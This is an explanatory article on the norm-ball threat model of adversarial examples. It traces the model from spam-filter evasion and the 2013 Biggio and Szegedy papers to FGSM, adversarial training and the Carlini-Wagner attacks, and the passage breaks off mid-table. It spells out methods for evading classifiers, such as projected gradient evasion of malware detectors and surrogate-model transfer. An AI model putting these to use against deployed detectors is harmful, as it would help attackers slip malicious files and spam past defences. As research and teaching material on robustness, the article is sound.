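# The norm-ball threat model of adversarial examples: its origins, its assumptions and the debate over them

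## What a norm ball is and what it assumes about an attacker

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The term covers a spam email with deliberately misspelled words, a disguise meant to fool a face-recognition camera, and a photograph of a pig that a model labels "airliner" because of faint computed noise added to the image. Researchers working on defences have mostly studied cases like the pig, and they use the term more narrowly to mean an ordinary input plus a small perturbation, written δ. Interest in such perturbations grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small to see could fool neural networks.

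Researchers usually measure how small a perturbation is with a norm, a rule that assigns it a single number for its size. A norm ball is the set of all inputs whose distance from the original under that norm is at most a fixed radius. Under the norm-ball threat model, the attacker may pick any input in the ball and none outside it.

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Security engineers use one to decide which attackers a defence should stop. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that even researchers with no interest in security need one, because without it a claim of robustness is either untestable or easily refuted. An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, or flip bits in the model's memory. Claims about attacks also need a threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey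 of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and can't be compared directly across different ones.

### Pictures, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey picture and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has pictures of 32×32 pixels, so each is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Ordinary image files allow 256 levels of brightness, so the smallest possible change to a number is 1/255. Each CIFAR-10 picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a perturbation is a move from one point to another.

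A classifier takes the list and returns a probability for each class, and its answer is the most probable class. The loss measures how badly the model does on one picture with a known correct label. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

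The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving how fast the loss would rise if one number went up slightly and the others stayed fixed. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from an MIT course, that training and attacking are nearly the same procedure. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on fixed pictures, while an attack adjusts the picture to raise the loss with the parameters fixed.

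Even when the loss has a small slope with respect to each of the 3,072 input numbers, changing them all can raise it a lot because the effects add up. Suppose every slope has size 0.05 and stays constant. Moving one number by 8/255 then raises the loss by less than 0.002. Moving all of them by 8/255, each in its harmful direction, raises it by about 4.8, enough to reduce the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to below 0.01. Random noise of the same size would change the loss very little, because the helpful and harmful moves would largely cancel.

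### Four ways to measure a perturbation

For a perturbation with entries δ₁ to δₙ, the Lp norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

Four versions appear in the literature:

- L0 is the number of changed entries. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves the count the same.) Some authors count pixels instead of colour entries. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, do this, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colours is.
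- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares.
- L∞ is the largest single change.

The radius of the ball, ε, is the attacker's budget. An L2 ball is round, while an L∞ ball is a box, because each number in the input may change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, note that L2 and L∞ limits usually produce small changes across all the pixels, which look like a slight blur, while an L1 limit produces large changes to a few pixels, which look like salt-and-pepper noise. L2 and L∞ are still the most popular norms, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) attributes this to practical reasons.

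Two changes to the same image can have almost the same L2 length but very different L∞ sizes. Suppose every one of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image rises by 8/255 (about 0.031), the usual L∞ budget for this dataset, and none passes the maximum of 1. The L2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white in the original image instead raises three values from 0 to 1. That change has an L∞ size of 1 and an L2 length of √3 ≈ 1.73.

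| Measure | Every number raised by 8/255 | One black pixel turned white |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (entries changed) | 3,072 | 3 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L∞ | 0.031 | 1 |

The two changes are practically equal in L2 norm, but the white pixel is about 32 times larger in L∞ and about 32 times smaller in L1. They also look very different, since one makes the whole picture slightly brighter and the other adds a white dot. An L∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains the brighter picture but not the one with the dot, while an L0 ball of three entries contains only the one with the dot.

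The arrangement of the changes does not affect any of the four numbers. If half of the entries went down by 8/255 instead of up, in a checkerboard or in the outline of a face, the left-hand column would stay the same.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the expected squared distance between two random points in this space as 512, which puts them roughly 22.6 apart. A step of 1.74 is short by comparison. Random points are pictures of pure static, however, so this figure is a poor guide to the distance between photos of a cat and a dog.

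### The robust error

With a norm and a budget fixed, researchers can define a score. Let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to input x, and let y be the correct label. The robust error is

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\right].$$

The indicator **1**{…} equals 1 if the classifier errs and 0 otherwise, so its maximum over δ equals 1 if the classifier errs anywhere in the ball around x. The expectation 𝔼 averages this maximum over pairs of inputs and labels, in practice those in a test set. For images, x + δ must also be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

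Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. If a model mislabels 10 of 100 unmodified test pictures, and an attack finds an error in the ball around 35 more, the measured robust accuracy is 55%. Since δ = 0 is always in the ball, the robust error cannot be lower than the ordinary error.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the same formula with the loss in place of the indicator. That version has useful gradients, so one can train a model to minimise it. They wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity between images. They used an L∞ ball and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future work.

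The formula averages over inputs and takes the worst case only within each ball. A robust accuracy of 55% therefore does not guarantee that the model will classify the next picture correctly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make this point explicitly in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

The maximum is hard to compute. In an L∞ ball of radius 8/255, each number can stay the same or move up to eight steps in either direction, which gives up to 17 values that an image file can store. That makes as many as 17³⁰⁷² pictures, roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, which is too many to check. Researchers instead run attacks, which search the ball by following gradients. A successful attack proves that an error exists, but attacks can also miss errors, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack may lower it. A certificate (a mathematical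 proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer) gives a lower bound.

A defence that ranks above another at one ε may rank below it at a different ε. Researchers can avoid choosing a single value by finding the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each input, then plotting robust accuracy against ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, did this for published defences and found that the curves cross. When they moved ε away from the value that a leading benchmark uses, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 shifted by at least five places in the L2 ranking. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, all ten models shifted by at least two places under L∞.

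The formula compares the model's answer at x + δ with the correct label of the original x. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) calls this corrupted-instance robustness and describes two alternatives. Prediction-change robustness ignores correct labels and counts any change in the model's answer. Error-region robustness uses the correct label of the altered input. Suppose a perturbation turns a handwritten 3 into an actual 8, and the model answers "8". The model has failed under the corrupted-instance definition but is right under the error-region definition. These two definitions agree only if every input in the ball has the same correct label as its centre.

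### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong label, such as a colleague's name from a face-recognition system. Targeted attacks are harder, since every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. The robust error above is untargeted. Some applications fit neither description well. For example, the maker of a malicious program wants the detector to label it harmless, but gains nothing if the detector labels a harmless program malicious.

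The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and may only be able to send inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might know the model's design but not its parameters. Black-box attackers have two main options. They can estimate a useful perturbation from the model's outputs on many queries, often fewer than 1,000 with recent methods, or they can train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the result also fools the real one.

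Defence research usually grants the attacker white-box access. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes it as the most challenging threat scenario and the focus of rigorous evaluation. This assumption comes partly from Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Carlini and colleagues add the practical argument that models that withstand white-box attackers also withstand black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

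The order of moves matters as much as what the attacker knows. Under the standard rules, the defender commits to a defence first, and the attacker then designs an attack against that particular defence, called an adaptive attack. If the attacker had to commit to a method first, the defender could collect samples of the attack and train on them.

### Six assumptions

Most people who work with norm balls know they are a simplification. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". Carlini and colleagues call it highly limited but defend it on the grounds that it is precise enough to support careful work, and that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Gilmer and colleagues are much harsher, and describe most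 of the defence literature as toy games with no link to any specific security concern. Ian Goodfellow is an author of both the Carlini and Gilmer papers. How much the simplification matters depends on six assumptions.

1. The starting point is a random draw from the data. Nearly every defence paper that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed hands the attacker an ordinary input to perturb, whereas a spammer can write a message from scratch.
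2. The correct label is constant in the ball. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) states the condition openly: the budget must be less than half the distance between classes, and there must be no ambiguous images.
3. Norm distance stands for visibility or effort. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is easy to do and hard to notice, yet for most pictures it is a large change in every Lp norm.
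4. One radius suits every input and every direction. A blurry frog and a sharp truck get the same ε, and so do a change to the empty sky and a change to the outline of the truck.
5. The attacker knows the model and moves after the defender. This is deliberately pessimistic, and it may overstate the danger from someone who gets a handful of tries before the site bans the account.
6. Any misclassification counts as success. Mistaking a cat for a dog adds exactly as much to the robust error as mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, whether or not anybody stands to gain from it.

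## The two papers of 2013

Two papers from 2013, written with different aims, already contained most of the norm-ball model. In *Evasion Attacks Against Machine Learning at Test Time*, published in September, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) asked whether an attacker could get malicious files past a detector. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posted online in December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2014) wanted to understand what neural networks had learned. Researchers working on spam filters had been dealing with similar problems for almost a decade.

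### Spam filters and the cost of changing words

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game. Each change to a message costs the spammer something, and a message that gets through earns a payoff. The spammer looks for the cheapest altered message that the filter accepts, and leaves the original unchanged if that costs too much. In the simplest version, the payoff was 20 and each added word cost 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. On a collection with 481 spam messages, a standard filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it. A filter designed to anticipate the spammer's strategy missed 93.

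The spammer can change a message as visibly as they like, provided it still sells the product. Within that limit the correct label stays the same, because a message that still sells the product is still spam.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic to assume that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. Their attacker can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They measured the cost of a message x by its distance from an ideal message xᵃ, the one with the best sales pitch:

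$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|.$$

This is a weighted L1 distance, with weights because deleting the product's name hurts a sales pitch more than deleting most other words. With all weights equal to 1, the distance is the number of words added or removed. For that case, Lowd and Meek gave an algorithm that starts from a legitimate message and works back towards the spam. It undoes changes one at a time, or swaps two changes for one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. They proved that, against a linear filter (one that adds up a fixed score for each word), the final message's distance from the spam is at most twice the minimum needed to pass the filter.

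They tried it on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of words changed was between 10 and 34, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list. The attack was slow, however, and took a median of between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages.

### Evasion within a maximum distance

These attacks worked on linear classifiers, and by 2013 some researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would be safer. Biggio and Roli recall the example of Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, who had built a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack fooled it on only 0.025% of the malicious files they tested, and they suspected that the nonlinearity was protecting the detector. But they had designed the attack with linear classifiers in mind, so its failure was weak evidence that the detector would resist an attack designed for a nonlinear one. The September 2013 paper,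 which Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote, presented such an attack.

Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The classifier gives each input a score g(x), positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. An attacker could stop as soon as the score drops below zero, but the defender could then defeat the attack by moving the threshold slightly. They therefore assume that the attacker wants the lowest score available:

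$$\min_x\; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max}.$$

Here x₀ is the original malicious sample, d is a measure of distance, and d_max is the largest distance allowed from x₀. An attacker with perfect knowledge minimises g itself. One with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of learning algorithm, but has to collect data, train a surrogate classifier and minimise the surrogate's score instead.

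If d comes from a norm, the allowed inputs form a norm ball, but Biggio and colleagues did not commit to any norm. They wrote that the distance depends on the application and should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. For spam, it might be the number of words the spammer can change before the message loses its meaning. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), a longer treatment from largely the same group, adds the example of a PDF, where a larger file takes longer to transmit and so infects fewer machines. The 2013 formulation also lets the analyst add separate constraints that are not distances, such as allowing the attacker to increase a feature but not decrease it.

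The attack is gradient descent with projection. At each step the attacker computes the direction in which the score falls fastest and moves the point a fixed distance that way. If the new point is farther than d_max from x₀, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. The attack stops when the score no longer falls.

Descent can go wrong in parts of the input space where there are no data. Training does little to constrain the classifier there, so the score may be flat, and a surrogate may be badly wrong about it. To keep the attack near real data, Biggio and colleagues added a second term:

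$$\min_x\; g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max}.$$

The x_i are n samples that the classifier labels legitimate. The function k is large when x is close to one of them and shrinks with distance, at a rate set by h. The sum therefore roughly estimates how densely legitimate samples fill the area around x, and λ sets its weight. They called it the mimicry component. It usually makes the attacker change the sample more, but gives the attack a better chance of working on the real classifier.

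They illustrated the effect on MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They attacked a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary as far as it can from the nearest training examples. They had trained it on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. The attacker had an L1 budget of 5000/255, or about 19.6, which is enough to turn roughly twenty black pixels white. With λ = 0, the score fell quickly and the SVM classified the 3 as a 7, although the image looked only faintly like a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

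The correct label for that mixture is unclear. This ambiguity would undermine a robustness test on digits, but it doesn't arise in detecting malicious PDFs, the application the group cared about. A PDF is malicious if it carries a working exploit, however much the rest of the file resembles a harmless document.

The PDF test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The classifiers took as input each file's counts of about 100 keywords that describe its structure. Removing an object and its keywords can break a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the attacker was allowed only to raise counts, with a limit of 50 in total. The researchers set each classifier to flag 0.5% of harmless files as malicious and measured how many malicious files it missed.

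The linear SVM missed almost all of the malicious PDFs after 5 to 10 keyword additions. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most influential weight, which was usually "/Linearized". An attacker who trained a surrogate on 100 samples, a fifth as many as the real detector had learned from, succeeded only slightly less often than an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector.

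Nonlinear SVMs were somewhat harder to evade, and small neural networks appeared to be by far the most secure of the three classifiers, but only under the plain attack. The networks' scores were almost flat over large regions, so for many files the plain attack had no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. Adding the mimicry term gave the attack a direction, and it then evaded the networks far more often.

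### The nearest misclassified picture

Szegedy and colleagues were studying how neural networks work and had no attacker in mind. In one part of their paper, they examined whether single units inside a network have meanings of their own, and found that random combinations of units look just as meaningful. According to Biggio and Roli, the part on adversarial examples began as another attempt to see what networks rely on. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer and expected it to affect the background or the shape of the object, but the changes were almost invisible.

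This contradicted Szegedy and colleagues' stated assumption that, for a small enough radius ε around a training input, any input in the ball "will get assigned a high probability of the correct class by the model". They thought such smoothness was usually reasonable to expect in computer vision, because "imperceptibly tiny perturbations of a given image do not normally change the underlying class".

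The first quotation is a claim about the model. A network's output varies continuously with its input, so some ball around every confidently classified picture must be free of errors. The surprise was that this ball could be smaller than the changes people fail to notice. The second quotation is a claim about the world. It states the label-preservation assumption in a form weak enough that few people would dispute it.

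To find the perturbations, they took a picture x and a wrong label l and posed the problem

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = l, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m,$$

where m is the number of values in the picture. The solution gives the closest valid picture that the network labels l. Solving this exactly is too hard, so they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty and minimised

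$$c\,|\delta| + \text{loss}_f(x+\delta,\, l).$$

The second term is low when the network gives l a high probability. The constant c sets how heavily distance is penalised. If it is too high, the picture barely changes, and if it is too low, the picture changes more than it needs to. They searched over c and, for each value, used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates curvature from recent gradients. This would give the true minimum if the loss were convex, but neural networks have non-convex losses, so the distances they found are upper bounds on the minimum, and closer misclassified pictures may exist.

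They reported the size of a perturbation as a distortion, √(Σδᵢ²/n), which is the L2 length divided by the square root of the number of values. It measures the typical change per value, so it can be compared between pictures of different sizes. For AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, the average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.006508. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They printed some of the altered pictures, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich".

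In the MNIST results, an adversarial distortion of about 0.06 made both a linear classifier and a network with two hidden layers of 200 units get every digit wrong. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times larger, made the digits hard for a person to read, yet accuracy was still 51%. Testing a model with random noise therefore reveals very little about its worst-case performance.

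### Perturbations that fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples arise from random flaws particular to each network by trying examples made for one model on others. Across six classifiers trained on the same digits, the error rate on examples made for a different model ranged from 2% to 87%. The highest rate was between two linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights.

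A second experiment also varied the training data. They split the MNIST training set into halves of 30,000 images and trained three networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half but had different numbers of units. Network C had the same design as A and learned from the second half. Each cell below gives two error rates. The first is for perturbations of about the smallest size that works on the network they were made for (a distortion of roughly 0.06), and the second is for the same perturbations enlarged to 0.1.

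| Digits altered to fool | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% / 100% | 26.2% / 98% | 5.9% / 43% |
| B | 6.25% / 96% | 100% / 100% | 5.1% / 22% |
| C | 8.2% / 27% | 8.2% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
| None (random noise of the same size) | 2.2% / 2.6% | 2.6% / 2.8% | 2.4% / 2.7% |

At the smallest size, examples made for network A fool network C, which was trained on different data, 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for noise. With larger perturbations, the rate rises to 43%, while noise of the same size still causes hardly any errors. So the perturbations can't just be accidents of one training run.

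Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input would almost never hit. This was meant to explain how a network could do well on new test pictures yet have errors right next to nearly all of them. They suggested that the pockets might be like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a randomly chosen point is almost never rational. They offered this only as a possible explanation, which later experiments tested, and said that they did not know how common the pockets were.

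Two further ideas in the paper point towards later defences. One was to add adversarial examples to the training data. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained with only a penalty on large weights. The improvement appeared only when training also included perturbed outputs from the hidden layers. The test used ordinary digits, so the aim at this stage was to improve accuracy rather than resist attack.

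The other idea was to calculate a limit on how much each layer of a network can stretch a change in its input. Multiplying these limits gives a cap on how far a perturbation of a given length can move the output. A low cap would prove that no adversarial example exists nearby, but AlexNet's was too high to show whether one did. Some later certificates of robustness use the same reasoning.

### Which parts came from where

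| | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A malicious sample | An ordinary picture |
| Fixed in advance | The largest distance allowed | The wrong label |
| What the search optimises | The classifier's score | The distance |
| Distance | Depends on the application; L1 in both tests | L2 |
| Why the correct label stays the same | The file keeps its exploit | The change is too small to see |
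| Reason for the attack | To get past a detector | To study the network |

The robust error has the same mathematical form as the problem in the September paper, which is to find the worst case within a fixed budget. It shares its subject matter with the December paper, where the inputs are ordinary pictures, the correct label is guaranteed to stay the same because the change is small, and any misclassification counts.

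The September formulation's mimicry term and its requirement to choose a distance that reflects the attacker's effort did not become standard. Its projected gradient attack did, although Biggio and Roli say that researchers working on deep networks rediscovered it independently.

### The dispute over priority

Nobody disputes the publication dates. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the December paper, calls the two discoveries concurrent. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he acknowledges that the September paper came out first and adds that his earliest written record of Szegedy's work is an email from 2012. Biggio and Roli also describe a parallel discovery that started from different premises.

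They object to the habit of dating the whole field to 2014. They place its beginning with the spam work of 2004, and mention even earlier experiments in which researchers fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) still treats the paper by Szegedy and his co-authors as the start of research on adversarial attack and defence, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) notes that people commonly trace the modern literature to the finding about small perturbations.

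Biggio and Roli say that the September paper contained the first experiment to show transfer, whereas Goodfellow credits the December paper. Which paper was first depends on what counts as transfer. In the September paper, the attacker trained surrogate PDF classifiers of the same kind as their targets, but on different files. In the main runs the attacker also labelled those files by querying the target, though the true labels worked about as well. The September paper was therefore the first to show that an attacker can succeed without the target's parameters and training data. The December experiments showed that an attacker may not need to know the target's design either.

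Goodfellow also says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the December paper, where it meant images with small perturbations. By 2018 he preferred the wider sense.

### Sensitivity and security

Biggio and Roli's more substantial objection is to the idea that an adversarial example should change the input as little as possible, which they call the main misconception about evasion attacks. The smallest perturbation that causes an error is a good measure of a model's sensitivity, but an attacker who can make larger changes will do better to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

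They recommend reporting a security evaluation curve, which plots performance against attack strength. Scionis and colleagues later drew such curves for published defences. In the PDF test, the curves plotted missed files against added keywords.

Their own example is the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 objects such as cups and detergent bottles. One version rejected any input that lay too far from the training data in the network's internal representation. This helped against small perturbations, so a test at one small budget would have made the defence look successful. With a larger L2 budget it failed, because the altered pictures became indistinguishable from the target class inside the network, even though they still did not look like a different object.

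Biggio and Roli go too far when they say that minimal perturbations support guarantees only against an average level of change. That is true of a single average, such as AlexNet's 0.006508. But a full list of distances, one for each test input, is enough to draw the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size for an attacker with full knowledge, provided the search found the minimum each time.

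The distances don't measure how confident the model is in the wrong label. A minimally perturbed picture lies at the boundary between two labels, so a slightly different model may well classify it correctly. In the December paper's transfer results, enlarging the perturbations made for network A raised network C's error rate from 5.9% to 43%. An attacker who has to work through a surrogate would choose the larger perturbations. Biggio and Roli also cite Carlini and Wagner, whose high-confidence attacks defeated several defences proposed against minimal perturbations.

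Letting the attacker use the whole budget does not settle how large the budget should be. In the spam and PDF work, its size depends on what the attacker stands to lose if, for example, a sales pitch stops working or a file spreads too slowly. Szegedy and colleagues did not have to justify a budget, because they had discovered that the perturbations were small. That small size became a limit on the attacker only when later researchers fixed ε in advance.

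## How a fixed budget became the standard rule, 2014 to 2018

Szegedy and his co-authors looked for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. By 2018 most researchers instead fixed a budget ε and asked whether any perturbation up to that size caused one. For a single image the two questions are equivalent, because a classifier is right everywhere in the ball of radius ε exactly when its smallest adversarial perturbation is larger than ε. A fixed budget is useful in practice because it gives a training procedure a target.

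### The precision of a pixel

An ordinary image file stores each value in 8 bits, so it loses any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that a classifier therefore has no good reason to treat two pictures differently when every value differs by less than that, at least if the classes are well separated. This condition applies to each value separately, however many change, so it leads to the L∞ norm.

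Taken literally, this argument supports only a tiny budget. A change too small for the file to record can't reach the classifier through a file. In their ImageNet example, Goodfellow and his co-authors set ε to the smallest step of an 8-bit image, which is close to what the argument supports. On MNIST they used 0.25, about 64 such steps, and gave a separate reason in a footnote. MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so a classifier should handle values that vary within a range of width 0.5, and people can still read such digits. This reason depends on which changes leave a digit readable rather than on the limits of sensors.

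### Why small changes add up

Szegedy's group had suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered through the input space. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that neural networks behave too much like linear models.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a perturbation δ changes its output by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Inside an L∞ ball, the most damaging choice moves every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight:

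$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\delta_i \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon m n,$$

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the output shifts by about 0.96. If every input moves by the same amount but in a random direction, most of the effects cancel. The typical shift is then εm√n, or about 0.017, assuming that all the weights have the same size. Suppose the output is the log-odds between two classes. A shift of 0.96 can overturn any answer that the model gives with a probability below about 72%, while a shift of 0.017 can overturn only those below about 50.4%.

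The aligned shift grows in proportion to n, although the perturbation's L∞ size stays the same. With the same average weight, a 299×299-pixel colour picture would give a shift of about 84. Training may produce smaller weights when there are more inputs, so the formula alone doesn't prove that larger pictures are easier to attack.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that they are close enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

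$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The formula keeps only the sign of each slope because a linear function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. If the loss were exactly a linear function of the picture, no other perturbation in the ball could increase it more. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this single step made a maxout network (a network built from linear pieces) misread 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

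They also tested the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets by moving a digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction, and found that the wrong answers filled a continuous stretch of the line. That would help to explain transfer, since a second model with similar weights will err over much of the same region. When the maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network behaves much less linearly because it is confident only near particular patterns. It still misread 55.4% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

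Carlini and Wagner later found more support for the linear view. The network's raw score for the target class changed almost linearly along the straight line from an original picture to an adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that linearity explains every mistake.

### Training on the attack

Szegedy's method needed many gradient computations for each adversarial example, which made it too slow to use throughout training. The new method needed only one, so Goodfellow and colleagues generated new adversarial examples against the current network at every training step and minimised the average of the losses on the original and perturbed pictures. The error rate on MNIST digits perturbed with ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

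Random noise did not work as a substitute for adversarial examples in training. Networks trained on digits with random changes of up to ε per pixel still misread between 86% and 90% of adversarial digits. As the arithmetic above shows, random changes have almost no effect on the output, so the network has nothing to learn from them.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, the worst case has an exact formula. With labels y = ±1 and a constant b, the largest loss in the ball is

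$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)\Big).$$

The term ε‖w‖₁ is the εmn from the earlier calculation. Minimising this expression over w trains the model against every perturbation in the ball at once. No such formula exists for a deep network, so training has to rely on the perturbations an attack finds. The 17.9% error comes from a test with the same one-step attack used in training, so a stronger attack could raise it.

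Training on a perturbed picture also requires a label, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave it the label of the original. They compared this to asking a human for labels, with the human replaced by a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

### Minimal perturbations remain the usual measure

For the next two years, many researchers kept looking for the smallest perturbation. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) defined an adversarial perturbation as the smallest one that changes the model's answer, and a model's robustness as the average length of that perturbation relative to the length of the input. Their algorithm treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to where the linear approximation puts the boundary between two classes, and repeats until the answer changes. They regarded the fast gradient sign method as a coarse approximation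 that could mislead people about how robust a model is.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, brought in the vocabulary of computer security. They sorted attackers along two scales. The first was the attacker's goal:

- lowering the model's confidence
- causing any wrong label
- producing an input, from any starting point, that gets a chosen label
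- making a particular input get a chosen label

The second was what the attacker has to work with, ranked from most to least: both the network and its training data, the network alone, data similar to the training data, the ability to query the model, or only a collection of inputs and outputs.

Neither scale includes a limit on how far the attacker may alter the input. Papernot and colleagues instead searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by whatever norm suits the application. Their attack computes how each output depends on each input feature, then changes the few pixels that do most to move the output towards the target label. On MNIST it produced the target label 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784.

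Carlini and Wagner built attacks for three norms and used them to break a prominent defence, defensive distillation. That defence trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, with a setting that makes the second network's predictions extremely confident. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every picture.

Like Szegedy's group, Carlini and Wagner minimised the perturbation's size plus a penalty for not yet reaching the target label t. They tried seven penalties and settled on this one:

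$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_p + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before the network converts scores into probabilities. The penalty falls as the target's score rises relative to the highest other score, and stops falling once the target leads by κ. With κ = 0 the search stops just across the boundary, while a larger κ produces a more confident mistake. A second search finds the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

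The choice of penalty changed the size of the perturbations by up to a factor of three. Penalties based on probabilities can be almost flat near the original image and steep further away, so no single value of c works for the whole search.

That formula works directly for L2. For L0, they ran the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributed least. For L∞, they penalised only the changes above a threshold, then lowered the threshold step by step. The averages below are for attacks on undefended networks, aimed at the wrong label that was easiest to reach.

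| | Pixels changed (L0) | L2 | L∞ |
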